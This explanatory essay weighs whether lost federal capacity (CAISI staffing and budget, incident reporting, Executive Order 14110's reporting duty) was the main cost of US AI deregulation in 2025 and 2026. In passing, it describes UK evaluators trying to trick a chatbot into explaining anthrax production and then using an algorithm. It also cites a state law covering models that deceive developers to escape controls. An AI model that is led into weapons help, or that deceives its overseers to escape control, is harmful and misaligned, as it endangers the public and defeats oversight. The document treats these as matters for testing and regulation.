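# Was lost government preparedness the main cost of AI deregulation?

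## What is the argument that unbuilt capacity was the main cost?

Under President Joe Biden, the US federal government had begun to oversee the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. President Donald Trump instead aimed to promote the industry and remove rules that hindered it. This shift from safety oversight to promotion, the 2025 turn, began on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

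According to this argument, the capacity that the government stopped building under AI deregulation was a larger loss than the rules it removed. That capacity includes technical staff, ways for officials to learn of problems, legal powers, and plans for disasters that an AI system causes or helps someone cause. The loss is considered larger because the gap becomes apparent only in a crisis and takes years to fill. The parts of this argument are spread across think-tank reports and commentaries from 2025 and 2026.

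### A fire code and a fire brigade

A town protects itself against fire with a fire code and a fire brigade. Under the code, owners must fit sprinklers, keep exits clear, and let inspectors in now. The brigade has trained crews, an alarm line, the right to break down doors, and regular drills, but it leaves most buildings alone in most years.

Direct oversight of AI, like a fire code, places duties and checks on companies now, such as a requirement to report safety test results. Preparedness, or capacity, is like a fire brigade. It is what a government can already do when a crisis starts, and it requires staff who understand the problem, information that reaches them, legal power to act, and rehearsed plans. A council that repeals its fire code hears from building owners at once, but if it stops recruiting firefighters, it may notice nothing until there is a fire.

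Oversight and preparedness overlap. Inspections teach a fire brigade the layout of buildings, and a duty to report test results likewise gives officials knowledge they would want in an emergency. A government that drops such a duty loses some of both, which makes the two losses harder to weigh against each other.

### The policy from 2023 to 2026

Eight events mark the period. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, covers those that happened up to the summer of 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in November 2025.

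- In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among much else required the developers of the largest models to report to the government.
- In November 2023 the Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models.
- In January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and three days later, as the Cato Institute recounts, signed a new order that made American "global AI dominance" the policy.
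- In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, and since autumn 2026 officially CAISSI).
- In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which puts private innovation first and also gives CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks.
- On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and which the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes as a significant shift in the federal approach.
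- In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits.
- In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported, at the head of a new Super Intelligence Force.

Clayton's remit includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI stands for superintelligence), according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. Such plans are preparedness in the ordinary sense, and they were added to the agenda 21 months after the turn to deregulation. Only weeks earlier, Sanger and Volz had called the government's approach to AI "the lightest possible" in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

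### What CNAS means by preparedness

Egan and colleagues divide preparedness into three capacities. The first, situational awareness, is the ability to detect new AI capabilities and risks and to work out what they mean for national security. The government needs information from developers to do this, and staff who can interpret it. The report recommends making CAISI the centre of that expertise and giving it much more money. Early warning is valuable because defences take time to build. If AI brings biological weapons within reach of more people, much of the remedy is ordinary biodefence. If AI automates hacking, the remedy includes stronger defences around critical infrastructure.

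Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly once a risk proves real. Federal rulemaking can take two to three years from proposal to final rule. Egan and colleagues compare this with the 180 days between Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan it commissioned, during which the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. They want officials to write playbooks in advance that list the powers available for each kind of risk and the people they must notify. They criticize the Action Plan because it improves the flow of information between agencies but contains no mechanism for changing policy quickly when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

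Incident response, in the report, means the government's ability to contain the damage from a crisis and learn from it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, ran two AI exercises in 2024, the first with participants including Microsoft and OpenAI, and drew on both for guidance issued in January 2025. Egan and colleagues call for regular exercises and a review board with the power to subpoena companies. They argue that without systematic investigation, officials may not recognise that AI played a part in a cyberattack or a biological incident. The three capacities reinforce each other, because awareness helps officials see which rules need changing, and they learn from each incident what to look for next.

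The CNAS report supports a policy that puts innovation first, praises the Action Plan as a foundation, and warns against heavy regulation aimed at speculative risks, so it is not an attack on the 2025 turn. It asks for preparedness within that policy, partly for the industry's own sake. It notes that American approvals of new reactors stopped for more than 30 years after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, although nobody died at Three Mile Island. If the government could handle a first serious AI accident calmly, AI might avoid a similar halt. The report does not say whether the loss of rules or the loss of preparedness mattered more.

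The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, puts more blame on the administration. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published two weeks after the June order, it argues that new openness to safeguards "will not by itself undo the evisceration" of the agencies that must carry them out. It says CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. The Center also wants more direct oversight than CNAS does. It calls on Congress to set testing standards and raises the possibility of licensing advanced models.

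Mary Ellen Callahan led the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which sent Biden a report on how AI might help people build such weapons, according to GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*. The title of her Federal News Network commentary of 29 October 2026, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, summarizes her argument, and she wants the rebuilding of government expertise to start now.

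The worry predates these texts. In early 2025, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged the new administration to keep the AI Safety Institute as a permanent body. In April 2025, Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warned that a government that fell behind in using AI could not respond well to AI-driven crises, and might then adopt the technology dangerously fast.

### The argument in five steps

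Put together in its strongest form, the case runs as follows.

1. The rules that Trump removed bound few companies, and lightly. The reporting duty of Executive Order 14110 fell on the developers of the largest models, and it required information from them, not permission to proceed. Nor did government testing depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to such testing voluntarily in 2024, and both described continuing work with CAISI in September 2025, eight months after the revocation, as Egan and colleagues note. The direct loss of protection then looks small. But the duty also informed the government, so this step is only as good as the answer to a further question: does news of AI incidents reach the government in time without it?

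2. Deregulatory periods also stop capacity from being built. Former officials told Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that the Biden administration had brought in more than 200 AI experts and that most had gone by April 2025. The White House had up to 30 people on biological threats under Biden and at times nobody with that sole task under Trump, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*; a White House spokesperson told the Post that its commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing". The tests here are whether the government has the technical staff to judge frontier models, and how much of the gap the 2025 turn caused.

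3. Capacity takes a long time to build. Money and laws can come fast: Congress and the president needed little more than a week in March 2020 to negotiate and enact the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law. Expertise comes more slowly, because an agency must find people, pay them enough and give them time to work together. Egan and colleagues call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks on the ground that effective countermeasures take time to develop. The step fails if governments can build quickly once something has frightened them, which makes the speed of building after a shock the thing to measure.

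4. The absence of capacity is costly mainly in a crisis. An official without prepared options must either do nothing or use whatever power is to hand. In June 2026 two of the most capable American models went dark worldwide for 18 days because of government action, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, makes the case for options between those extremes. What legal powers the government could use in an AI emergency is one test of this step. Banking crises and pandemics supply another, since in those fields the crises have already come.

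5. So the larger harm arrives late and is hard to see. The Pentagon office responsible for the safe military use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The public learned of this in October, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published its findings, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports. No accident had drawn attention to the empty desks. This last step follows from the others, and only the evidence on all of them together can settle it.

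The evidence that the government stopped building capacity needs the most care. Not everyone who left was fired. The DHS AI Corps, a team of about 50 technologists, shrank as people resigned or accepted a buyout, and its former head said in an interview for FedScoop's *AI Corps leader leaves Homeland Security for US Digital Response* that the department fired none of them while he was there. A bigger problem for the argument is that the drive to shrink the federal workforce went well beyond AI. A president can lift rules on AI companies without cutting civil servants, or do the reverse, so the costs of cutting staff are not automatically costs of AI deregulation.

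Some of Trump's allies would separate deregulation from government capacity in this way. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, praises the repeal of "burdensome Biden-era regulations" but also finds the government not fully prepared for AI. It calls on Congress to give CAISI a statutory basis and more money, and points to the US Tech Force, a programme that the administration announced in December 2025 to place cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies. The administration was therefore building capacity while it deregulated, though only after a large loss of capacity. Seven months after the announcement, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* still described an "urgent shortage" of staff with the right expertise, although Horizon had reason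 to stress the shortage because it was launching a fellowship to fill such posts.

The evidence from the Pentagon is also mixed. The department's council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump took office, and resumed in August 2025, after the turn to deregulation. Mahmood thinks the government had been "dangerously behind on AI" for years. If so, some of the apparent damage from 2025 comes from older neglect.

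Preparedness is also useful outside crises, so the step about crises somewhat understates its value. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their models' safeguards, according to Egan and colleagues. Mahmood believes that a small office tracking the growth of computing could have foreseen AI's energy shortage years ahead.

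The argument that lost capacity was the main cost succeeds if the expected damage from that loss exceeds the value of the protection lost with the rules. The expected damage is roughly *p* × *D* × *s*, where *p* is the chance of a serious AI crisis before the missing capacity returns, *D* is the extra damage that an unprepared government would fail to prevent, and *s* is the share of that damage attributable to the 2025 turn. Each of the usual objections gives a reason to think one of these terms is small. If governments build fast once alarmed, the gap closes sooner and *p* is lower. If capacity on paper tends to fail in practice, *D* is small. If a government that kept Biden's order would have built little anyway, *s* is close to zero. The value of *s* depends on what would have existed without the 2025 turn, a counterfactual that nobody can observe directly.

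Claiming that a harm stays hidden until a crisis is also convenient, because calm years can't refute it. The claim is credible only to the extent that its parts can be checked: who left and who replaced them, what officials did when trouble came in 2026, and how other fields fared after similar cuts.

### The order as the cost

Critics of the 2023 order argue that the order itself did the harm, and that revoking it removed that harm. The Cato Institute reports that Trump called it excessively regulatory and an obstacle to American innovation in a race against China. In September 2026, when a reporter asked whether he was concerned about human extinction, he said he was not, and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". On this view, every month of delay at an American laboratory makes the country less secure.

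A separate objection is legal. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and question industry for national defence. According to Egan and colleagues' summary, critics replied that he had stretched a defence power into peacetime regulation of private business without any urgent need. This objection would hold even if the duty had cost companies nothing, and Congress could resolve it by passing a clear statute.

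The complaint about burden is harder to reconcile with the claim that the rules were few and light. If the reporting duty was only a small burden on companies, revoking it brought little benefit and little loss of oversight. A critic can respond that investors also react to the rules they expect, and that the order suggested more were coming. Europe is the usual example. Egan and colleagues report that only three of the 203 companies that first passed a value of $1 billion in 2024 came from the European Union, and they blame regulation in part. But they are describing the effects of extensive privacy, platform and AI law, along with older disadvantages, which are a poor guide to the effects of a duty to file reports. Even a reader who agrees with the critics about the order is left with Mahmood's position that the rules deserved to go and that the government still lacks the people it needs.

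## Does the government have the technical staff to judge frontier models?

CAISI is the main federal office responsible for finding out what new frontier models can do. Its small, well-regarded team kept testing models through 2025 and 2026. Congress gave it $10 million in each of three fiscal years, while the models improved and the White House gave it more duties. Whether that amounts to lost capacity depends partly on what the work involves.

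### How evaluators work

Evaluators need access to a model, ideally before its public release, and developers provide it under voluntary agreements. CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI and examines unreleased models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* But developers can decline. Egan and colleagues found no explicit mention of sharing with the government in the published documentation for Google's Gemini 2.5 or xAI's Grok 4. They also relay an account of a frontier developer whose lawyers advised it not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because cooperation might expose it to liability and regulation. CAISI's staff therefore have to keep the trust of the companies whose products they test.

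The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at UK AISI who spent part of a day trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. These tests measure a model's safeguards. Measuring its underlying ability takes more experiments, because performance depends on scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Evaluators try different set-ups to find the model's best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check whether it solved a task by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed, as IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) explains in its 2026 costing of CAISI's work. Without this check, a score can be too high or too low.

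Someone must then work out what the result means for national security. If a model correctly answers most questions about growing a dangerous virus, how much that matters depends on which steps would-be attackers can't already manage, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in July 2025 that federal agencies suit this work because they already employ the weapons experts. Egan and colleagues add that testing the best models shows what many more people will be able to use, since the same abilities reliably appear in cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable models within a short time.

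Finally, evaluators advise policymakers, but IFP describes the briefings policymakers get as infrequent and sanitized, and blames a shortage of experts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2024, the budget year that ended in September 2024. CAISI received the same amount in 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer and IFP both give about $15 million for 2026 because they include half of a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computing. CAISI received that award over 2025 and 2026.

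That award is mostly or wholly a loan, so at least part of it must be repaid from later budgets. Egan and colleagues write that agencies must usually repay such awards in full within five years. By November 2025 the fund had transferred almost 60 per cent of the money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, and NIST had repaid 20 per cent. The required repayment may be less than the full amount, because the fund set a minimum repayment of half for new awards in February 2024, five months before it announced this one, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

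The 2024 figure is also uncertain. Egan and colleagues note that the amount actually committed that year may have been closer to $6 million. If so, CAISI's resources more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, a period that includes the 2025 turn to deregulation. However, the fund announced its award while Biden was still president.

None of these figures shows a cut to CAISI's appropriation. The claimed loss of preparedness is growth that did not happen. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to test frontier models, assess Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, and develop standards for highly secure data centres. A flat budget covers a smaller share of a growing workload, but the size of the shortfall depends on how large CAISI ought to be.

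### What would be enough?

Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year. They start from a salary of $190,000, just below the ceiling of the standard federal pay scale. They add 30 per cent for benefits and 50 per cent for indirect costs, which makes $342,000 per employee. A staff of 100 costs $34.2 million. Contracts, grants, events and travel add $20 million, and computing adds $5 million.

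Of the 100 employees, 35 would be subject specialists: ten on hacking, ten on biology, ten on Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five on risks from other foreign adversaries. Another 20 would be general evaluators and AI scientists, and ten would work on information security. The other 35 would lead the centre, deal with companies and other governments, and handle legal, operational and other work. At the same cost per head, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 29 people, with nothing left for computing or travel.

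IFP gets a higher figure by starting from the tasks in the Action Plan. It assumes almost the same cost per technical employee, about $350,000, but more work. The four groups of tasks would cost $52 million, nearly half of it for developing tests and standards. Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million. IFP estimates that a "limited" CAISI that ran only basic evaluations and set baseline standards would need $26 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican sponsoring a bill to put CAISI into law, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the true need was closer to $100 million. He had conceded during work on the bill that nobody could yet know the exact amount.

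| Annual sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 (FedScoop) |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of the modernization award (IFP, Transformer) |
| $26 million | A limited CAISI (IFP) |
| $27 million | The administration's request for CAISI in fiscal 2027 (IFP) |
| $59.2 million | A CAISI with 100 staff (Egan and colleagues) |
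| $84 million | A CAISI able to do all its Action Plan work on AI readiness (IFP) |
| $88 million | UK AISI in fiscal 2026 (Egan and colleagues) |
| About $100 million | Obernolte's estimate for CAISI (FedScoop) |

The higher American estimates come from people who want a bigger CAISI, and none of them shows that a centre half the size would misjudge a particular model. The administration's request is better evidence that $10 million is too little, because a White House committed to light regulation asked Congress for $27 million. It did so before the spring 2026 release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can carry out cyberattacks. In November 2026 Congress had still not agreed a budget for fiscal 2027. The Energy Department was running at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that lasted until 11 December, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need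 for more funding*. If the Commerce Department was funded on the same terms, CAISI still had its old budget.

More money would also buy less than the totals suggest, because the people who can test a frontier model can also help build one. The best-paid post in NIST's AI evaluation budget for fiscal 2025 offered $164,000 a year. In November 2025, OpenAI advertised a role on its evaluation team at $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares. Even the salary in Egan and colleagues' plan falls below OpenAI's range. Kratsios told Obernolte's hearing that CAISI needs more resources and should recruit talented people for "tours of duty" rather than expect them to make a career there.

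### The British comparison

UK AISI initially received about $134 million and was due $88 million for fiscal 2026, according to Egan and colleagues. Transformer says it has almost six times CAISI's funding, whereas ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts the modernization award and the Associated Press does not. $88 million is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the award and 8.8 times its $10 million without it. A British budget of $80 million, perhaps from a different exchange rate or year, would give a ratio of eight.

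The gap in people is smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute advertises more than 100 technical staff on its website, and Transformer puts its total staff at more than three times CAISI's. Britain has already hired about as many technical staff as the entire workforce that Egan and colleagues want for CAISI. The British institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

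IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That comparison proves little, because testing a model for help with anthrax costs roughly the same in London as in Washington, however large the national budget. The absolute figures are more informative, as is the fact that most of the companies whose models UK AISI tests are American.

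British work narrows the gap in practice, because the two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, and companies can fix a flaw whoever finds it. But relying on that work makes American officials depend on another government's priorities and willingness to share, and they would still need their own staff to apply the results to American secrets and infrastructure.

### Three directors in 2026

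CAISI's technical leadership has been steadier than its management. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, to oversee model evaluations (Cooper 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). Christiano had earlier led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, and he was still head of AI safety in July 2026.

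CAISI changed directors repeatedly in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April and lasted four days before the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

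An acting director doesn't prove decline, since UK AISI also has an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Burns's removal is more worrying for recruitment. Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them learned at one of a handful of companies. If a quarrel with a former employer can end a government appointment within a week, some of them will reasonably stay in their current jobs.

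The White House has also become more involved in running CAISI. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under them, according to reporting by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

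Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. In June 2026, when CAISI was still wholly inside the Commerce Department, its tests appear to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's models, which gives some support to the second view. But Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments, so the critics have reason to worry about who would control its findings.

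Britain is also moving its institute towards the centre of government. A minister told Parliament that it would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported in July 2026. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, already advises the prime minister. The institute combines this closeness with a large technical staff and an established role across government. CAISI's new arrangement is informal and depends on a few officials. One of them, Cairncross, lost his job in November, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports, little more than a month after news of the planned move.

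### Staff elsewhere in government

CAISI can identify a danger, but other agencies must do much of the defending. CISA is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, yet according to IFP it still lacked access to Mythos weeks after the model's release. By the Brennan Center's count, it had also lost a third of its staff. CISA needed access as well as staff, because an agency that had lost so many people could have made less use of the model. In November 2026 senators were still questioning Trump's nominee to lead CISA about proposed cuts to its budget and workforce.

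Trump's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut NIST's funding by almost a third, while the House proposed a smaller cut and the Senate a small increase. Egan and colleagues write that older financial problems had already left NIST short of people and equipment. The Associated Press reports that staff have left CAISI itself but doesn't say how many.

Most of the 200 or so AI experts who, according to Bennett's sources, were hired under Executive Order 14110 have left. This is the clearest loss of staff, and it is larger than any recorded at CAISI. But it is only a rough measure of lost evaluation capacity, because an engineer who builds chatbots for an agency may not know how to test whether a model could help someone culture a pathogen.

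Agencies still need such staff in a crisis, because they have to understand the AI tools they run. Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security work at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that cutbacks had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking every AI task (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted the tools to do more of the work on their own, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Other officials at the same event described growing AI programmes with proper controls, so his experience may not be typical.

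### If CAISI kept its experts, what did it lose?

CAISI's survival is evidence against the claim that deregulation destroyed the government's ability to judge AI. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. It is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In September 2025, three months after it was renamed, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and found them more expensive than American ones and susceptible to certain attacks. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. This suggests that the testing is useful, though a company may also prefer a technical office it knows to a stricter regulator.

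CAISI's small staff limits how much it can do. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. These lists are an imperfect measure, since CAISI may report sensitive findings privately, and it helped both companies find weaknesses in 2025. Still, one would expect such a difference, given that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI's appropriation can pay for about 29 people, who would have to cover biology, hacking, foreign models and the unreleased products of five large developers.

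## Does news of AI incidents reach the government in time?

CAISI's staff can test only the models that companies bring them, and a test before release can't show what goes wrong later. To learn about later problems, officials need a reporting channel, which is a fixed route, voluntary or required, for getting news of an incident or a dangerous capability to people who can act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* describes how one might work. In its example, a company discovers that its new model can find and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems by itself. The company tells a government coordinator, who judges the urgency and brings in working groups, so that the news reaches "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the threat.

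News can arrive late because the company hasn't noticed the problem, because it has noticed and kept quiet, or because officials know and don't warn the defenders. A legal duty to report mainly helps when a company is keeping quiet.

### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to demand reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to describe:

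- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm, and what the company did about them.

Until the government issued testing guidance, the company had to report the results of any tests it had run of its model related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or the model's ability to copy itself.

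Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach the main threshold in under 12 days.

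The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act. Bullock (2024) explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the US government had used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of industries relevant to defence, including one of the AI industry in 1994. A permanent reporting duty was new, but Bullock thought it lawful because the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure.

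Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The order therefore produced information for the government at least once.

### The rule that Commerce never finished

In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports regular. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the bureau each quarter if it planned, within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a sufficiently large cluster. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

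BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, the work of two or three full-time employees. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted standardized questions limited to national security, but Bullock found that neither objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission from the Center for Data Innovation, criticized the use of computing thresholds.

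Bullock saw the rule partly as a way for officials to learn which information mattered and how to interpret it. The bureau could ask about topics beyond those listed in the rule, and a company that ignored its requests would risk civil and criminal penalties. Staff who had read two years of such reports would have known more when an emergency began.

However, the rule would have been a poor way to alert the government to incidents. Neither the order nor the draft set a deadline for reporting an accident or an attack. The quarterly emails covered planned training and new clusters, so an incident would have come up only if one of the bureau's questions covered it.

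Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the Biden administration left office 101 days later without publishing a final rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* recounts that Trump froze pending regulations on the day he revoked the order, which paused the draft. Section 705 remained in force. The government had never had a working system for reporting incidents, so it did not lose one in 2025. The policy change ended a plan for quarterly reports that had so far produced a single survey.

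### Did any model cross the threshold?

A common claim is that no model ever crossed the threshold, so the duty affected nobody. Longterm Wiki, an online reference, makes the narrower claim that the threshold was "never triggered before revocation". BIS gave this some support in September 2024, when it wrote that the threshold was higher than all or virtually all models then in use.

The broad claim is wrong. The first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations and that xAI's next model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 was the largest known training run when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S.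 or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited the estimate that September.

These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rest largely on xAI's often vague public statements. But either model would fall below the threshold only if its true figure were less than a quarter of the estimate. The evidence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold is much weaker, because Epoch's speculative estimate is 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range that extends well below 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appears to have stayed under the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25.

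The narrower claim is true of released models, but the reporting duty also covered training that was under way or planned. xAI released Grok 3 within weeks of the revocation. A model that size takes months to prepare, so xAI was almost certainly working on it while the order was in force. The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell what xAI reported.

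The duty would also soon have covered many more models unless Commerce raised the threshold, as the order allowed. In May 2025, Epoch's median projection was about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This projected growth weakens the argument that little was lost because the rules bound so few companies in January 2025.

### What replaced the duty

After the revocation, the government relied on voluntary testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic already had. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release for dangers including hacking and biological weapons, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). xAI's agreement came about 15 months after the release of Grok 3, the first model known to be above the old reporting threshold.

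Trump's Executive Order 14409, which followed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", which officials identify through a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability. The order asks for access up to 30 days before release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The administration withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order does not require licensing or preclearance.

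These arrangements give officials more than the old duty did in one respect, because a government tester who can use the model learns things that a company's written answers may leave out. But officials with access to a model may still not hear of an incident, which can happen during a company's own tests, before the 30 days begin, or long after release.

Egan and colleagues also describe how a voluntary system gives companies a reason to hide flaws. A company that discloses a flaw looks worse than rivals that stay silent, even if their models have the same flaw. The more serious the flaw, the more a company stands to lose by disclosing it. Egan and colleagues therefore want the White House and CAISI to plan now for mandatory information sharing and testing, in case the voluntary system fails. They also want Congress to protect whistleblowers, who could give officials information that a company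 had withheld.

A legal duty to report reduces this problem because rivals that stay silent would be breaking the law. Keeping the reports confidential would reduce it further. But a company that expects a report to cause it trouble can still avoid filing one by reading the definition of an incident narrowly.

### Duties in California, New York and Europe

The federal reporting duty has ended, but other jurisdictions have introduced duties that do cover incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

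The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A serious hack that injured nobody could easily fall outside this definition.

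New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers of models above it must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies the Act, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. These deadlines also apply when a company has only reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was involved.

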